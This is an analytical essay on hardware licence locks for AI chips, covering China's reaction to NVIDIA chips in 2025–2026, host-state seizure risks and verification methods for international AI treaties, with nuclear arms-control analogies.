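A lock of this kind would do more against smuggling than anything in the Chip Security Act, provided smugglers could not break it cheaply. But it would also give whoever issued the licences the power to shut down chips in other countries, which the Act's supporters have said they do not want. It would come too late for chips already in China. NVIDIA might be able to add a licence check to some of them through new firmware, but the owner of a working smuggled GPU has no reason to install it.

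## Foreign governments and treaties

In 2025, China's cyberspace regulator was already worried about the power to shut down chips in other countries. On 31 July, it summoned NVIDIA to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker AI chip that the company sold in China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said that, according to American experts, NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA denied anyone could remotely access or control its chips.

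The fifth premise, that governments will not interfere with hardware guarantees, is harder to defend when the states involved are rivals. Apple could at least challenge the British government before a tribunal, but no court has authority over both the United States and China. A government that distrusts a foreign chip can also block its import. China's regulator raised its objection while the Chip Security Act was still a bill.

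### What happened to sales in China

The summons was not itself a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. NVIDIA had more to fear from losing customers. In 2023, the American memory-chip maker Micron failed a security review by the same regulator. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other companies became wary of them.

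Within two weeks of the summons, officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work (Bloomberg, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). In September the regulator told companies to cancel their orders for another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D (Bloomberg, *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025). By November the government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025).

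The United States approved sales of the much stronger H200 in January 2026. That same week, Chinese officials told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. The first deliveries arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). On 17 November, NVIDIA told investors it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why, according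 to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Security fears and industrial policy

Chinese agencies seem to have emphasised different reasons for keeping American chips out. In Notebookcheck's August 2025 account, the cyberspace regulator cited security when it told companies to halt H20 orders. The planning agency, which had long wanted China to make its own chips, asked companies to stop buying NVIDIA chips altogether. Senior officials were also angry about remarks by the US commerce secretary that they considered insulting.

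The limited approvals of 2026 look more like industrial policy. AsiaOne cites a report that officials would let companies buy some H200s for training models but wanted them to prioritise Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Chinese chips could not yet match the H200, so the policy protected domestic chipmakers where they could already compete. But a cautious security official might have drawn the same line, because a remote shutdown would interrupt a training run, whereas it could cut off millions of customers from an inference service at once.

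The buyers seem much less worried. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million units of a less powerful NVIDIA card, and by late October 2026 the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server had tripled in a year. Security was probably a concern for government and military work, but industrial policy better explains why the restrictions extended so far beyond that work.

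Chip designers might reassure a security official by proving convincingly that a chip has no backdoor, but that proof would give an industrial planner no reason to buy the chip. The United States may also stop selling advanced chips to China. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. If China relies more on its own chips, rules built into American chips will cover less of its computing.

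### What possession gives a host state

Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 AI chips in another country. The host state controls the land, the power supply and the police. It can forbid local staff to obey the head office, order them to run a particular computing job, or send soldiers to seize the chips.

Russia used this kind of power over airliners in 2022. Russian airlines were flying more than 400 planes, worth roughly $10 billion, that belonged to foreign leasing companies. When Western sanctions forced the owners to end the leases, Russia restricted the planes' export and let its airlines re-register them at home. Bermuda, where many of them had been registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts, but many of the planes kept flying inside Russia. In 2025 a London judge ordered insurers to compensate several of the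 owners, so legal title was worth a lot of money even though it did not bring the planes back.

Bermuda's suspension was like revoking a chip's attestation certificate. Other countries would no longer accept the plane, but it could still take off. An expiring licence would go further, because the seized chips would eventually slow down or stop.

The chips might do a lot of computing before their permits expire. Suppose each chip needs a new permit every 30 days, the renewal dates are evenly spread, and the licensing company stops all renewals as soon as the soldiers arrive. The average chip then has 15 days left on its permit. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the 100,000 chips will perform about 5 × 10²⁵ more operations, five times the EU's threshold. With one-day permits the total would fall below 2 × 10²⁴, but a day-long network failure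 could then stop the whole data centre.

A cut-off also can't recover the chips or delete a model that the host has already copied. The host's laboratories could try to remove the licence check, using the kind of physical access that enclave makers exclude from their threat models. The host might also retaliate against the cloud company's other property. But the cut-off would make the chips less worth seizing, which may be enough to discourage a government that wants them mainly for their computing power.

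The same feature makes the chips less attractive to buy. Suppose a government values a foreign chip at 100 and a domestic one at 60, and both sell for the same price. If a cut-off would only make the foreign chip worthless, the government should buy it as long as the chance of a cut-off is below 40 per cent. But a cut-off is most likely during a crisis, when losing the chip could do further damage. If that damage came to 300, the government should buy the foreign chip only if the chance was below 10 per cent, since 100 − 400 × 0.1 = 60. This invented example shows why a government might refuse a chip that its own companies are eager to buy. The government's decision depends on its own estimate of the chance, so it can be deterred as easily by a suspected off-switch as by a real one.

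Other countries have similar concerns about American oversight. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) discusses a draft US rule, since withdrawn, that might have sent American officials into foreign data centres to inspect servers and read logs. It argues that data centres on a country's own soil would increasingly become a US "enclave", or territory under foreign authority. A Chinese university has an obvious reason to warn other countries about American chips. Even so, the United Arab Emirates accepted strict American conditions, including removing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Governments without a good alternative may decide that the chips are worth the loss of control.

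### Six ways to check on a rival

A treaty might avoid some of these problems if its members could check one another's computing without giving anyone an off-switch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to confirm both that a state is telling the truth about the computing it declares and that it isn't hiding any more. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

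| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Record traces of what the chip runs | A rival may have designed or made the chip |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Measure power use, for example, to estimate how much work the chips did | Checking the declared work needs separate computers that both sides trust |
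| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage and protect staff who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in what people say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

Security features in the chip reveal the most because the chip has to handle the actual program, data and model weights. A network tap captures only what the chips send to one another, and a power meter measures only how much electricity they use.

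But the same closeness makes these features hard to trust. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and China uses American-designed chips. China might worry that the chips will leak its models or stop working in a crisis. If China uses its own chips, the United States has to worry about relying on monitoring features designed by the country being monitored. A hidden circuit of 8,000 transistors would take up one ten-millionth of an H100. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved problem.

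Attestation won't reassure a Chinese official who suspects NVIDIA, because NVIDIA signs it. In August 2025 the official newspaper *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company, according to Arab News' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. It is much easier to prove that a backdoor exists, by finding one, than to prove that there is none.

### Devices that both sides can inspect

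One reply is to leave the AI chip unchanged and put a separate device, such as a network tap, next to it. A tap has far less to do than an AI chip, so it can be much simpler, and inspectors have fewer places to check for a hidden circuit. Both governments could approve the device's design, watch the factory and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

The tap would record data moving between the chips, and the data centre would declare which programs had produced it. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen segments of the work on a small cluster of computers that both sides had secured. If 5 per cent of the segments were falsely declared and inspectors reran 100 of them, they would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one. The same AI program can give slightly different results each time it runs, so inspectors would also need a way to tell harmless differences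 from false declarations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

Britain and Norway have tried to build such a device for nuclear disarmament, where an inspector needs to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning the warhead's design. From 2007 they jointly developed an instrument that measured radiation from the container and showed the inspector only a green or a red light. This was a research exercise between friendly countries, and the instrument only had to check one narrow thing, whereas an AI tap would have to analyse huge amounts of changing data without revealing the model.

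Some useful devices might be simpler. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast cables inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. To train one large model, many such groups would have to exchange updates constantly. Two terabytes of updates, or two bytes for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model, would take about four and a half hours to cross a one-gigabit link. The same link could carry millions of words a second, so the chips could still answer customers' questions. Inspectors can check a cable without trusting the chip's designer. However, engineers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works today may fail later.

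Open designs are another possibility. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop public, thoroughly examined designs for the parts of a chip that handle startup, encryption and tamper protection. Chinese and American engineers could then check the same designs for flaws. Someone would still have to show that the manufactured chips matched the designs.

A third reply is to use several layers, so that no single layer has to be trustworthy. If each of the six had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violator would escape them all only 1.6 per cent of the time. But their failures might be linked. If a state used unregistered chips in a secret building, all three technical layers might miss them, and the chance of escaping the other three would be 12.5 per cent. A government that frightened its staff into silence could weaken both whistleblowing and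 interviews.

Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the technical layers until much more research is done, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras if the host state lets them in. Getting and keeping that permission would take a legal commitment.

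### Nuclear seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used tamper-evident devices between distrustful states for decades. After measuring a container of nuclear material, its inspectors may close it with a wire seal that ends in a small metal cap. The agency photographs a unique pattern of scratches inside the cap before use and checks it again after an inspector removes the seal. The agency uses cameras where seals would be impractical.

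Anyone with wire cutters can open the container. The agency says it aims to detect a diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of detection. It tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of weapon-ready plutonium within about a month.

In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitored the site, knew immediately. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in February the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. Other governments had more than three years' warning from the monitoring equipment but could not agree on how to respond.

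The IAEA supplies its own seals, so they are a better model for a jointly approved network tap than for a security feature built into a rival's chip. Nuclear material is also easier to check than computation, because inspectors can weigh it and measure its radiation, whereas a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model. A sealed container can stay shut for years, so any opening is suspicious, but a data centre runs all the time, and its monitors have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. A state that diverts plutonium still has to make a bomb, while a state that finishes training a model can copy it to other data centres within hours.

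### The warheads left in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Over the next two years, different governments held or claimed different kinds of power over them.

| | Soviet warheads in Ukraine | American-owned chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Physical custody | Ukraine, whose forces ran the bases from 1992 | The host state |
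| Control over use | Russia, which kept the launch codes | Whoever renews the licences |
| Legal title | Disputed: Ukraine's parliament claimed ownership in 1993, and Russia rejected the claim | The American cloud company |

Russia had promised not to use the weapons without Ukraine's agreement, but Ukraine had no technical means of stopping a launch order, only its soldiers at the bases. Ukraine could not launch the weapons without the codes, though it might have been able to change this eventually, because Ukrainian companies had built some of the missiles and guidance systems.

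Custody of Soviet nuclear warheads gave Ukraine something to bargain with. In January 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in return for nuclear fuel, American aid and assurances about its security. That December, in Budapest, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

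The launch codes worked for more than four years, long enough for the governments to negotiate. The written assurances failed, and the memorandum gave Ukraine little recourse beyond consultations and an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Supporters of hardware enforcement can fairly point out that a legal commitment between states may be much weaker than a technical control.

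Locked chips would not give a host state the bargaining power that nuclear warheads gave Ukraine. Other governments wanted the warheads out of Ukraine, even though it could not fire them, because it might have learned how or someone might have stolen one. A locked AI chip is worth much less to everyone, and newer chips will overtake it within a few years. The lock on a chip might also be easier to defeat, because engineers with 100,000 seized chips can ruin a hundred of them learning how to unlock the rest, without the risk of a nuclear accident that comes with tampering with a warhead.

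### What a treaty still has to supply

Even with perfect monitoring, the parties to a treaty would have to agree on what counts as an AI chip, a training run and a data centre large enough to inspect. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to train one large model together, so a definition that covered only huge data centres would leave a loophole. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule makes anyone safer.

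The parties would also need somebody to settle disputes, because they may agree on the facts and still disagree about what they mean. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, but it did not restrict radars for tracking objects in space. The United States called the radar a violation, and the Soviet Union replied that it was for tracking space objects. The treaty set up a commission where the two sides could discuss such questions, but neither had to accept the other's view. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. Parties to an AI treaty could have a similar dispute over whether a large computation detected by a network tap was weather research or part of a forbidden training run.

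A treaty also has to set consequences for a breach. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate with verification could count as a violation, so a state could not avoid the consequences by switching off the monitors. They are cautious about devices that can punish as well as observe, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. This requirement resembles the update quorums proposed for FlexHEG, in which a state might use its vote to protect an ally.

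The withdrawal clause may be the hardest part of an AI treaty to write. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If an AI treaty relied on locked chips, its members would have to decide what happened to the locks when a state left. A state that would lose its data centres by leaving might never sign, because it would expect to leave only in an emergency, when it most needed them. If the locks opened as soon as a state withdrew, the hardware would constrain that state only while it chose to stay in the treaty. The members could compromise by unlocking a twelfth of a departing state's chips each month, which would give the others up to a year to respond. They would have to agree on that schedule, and on who would hold the keys during a withdrawal, before the chips went into use.
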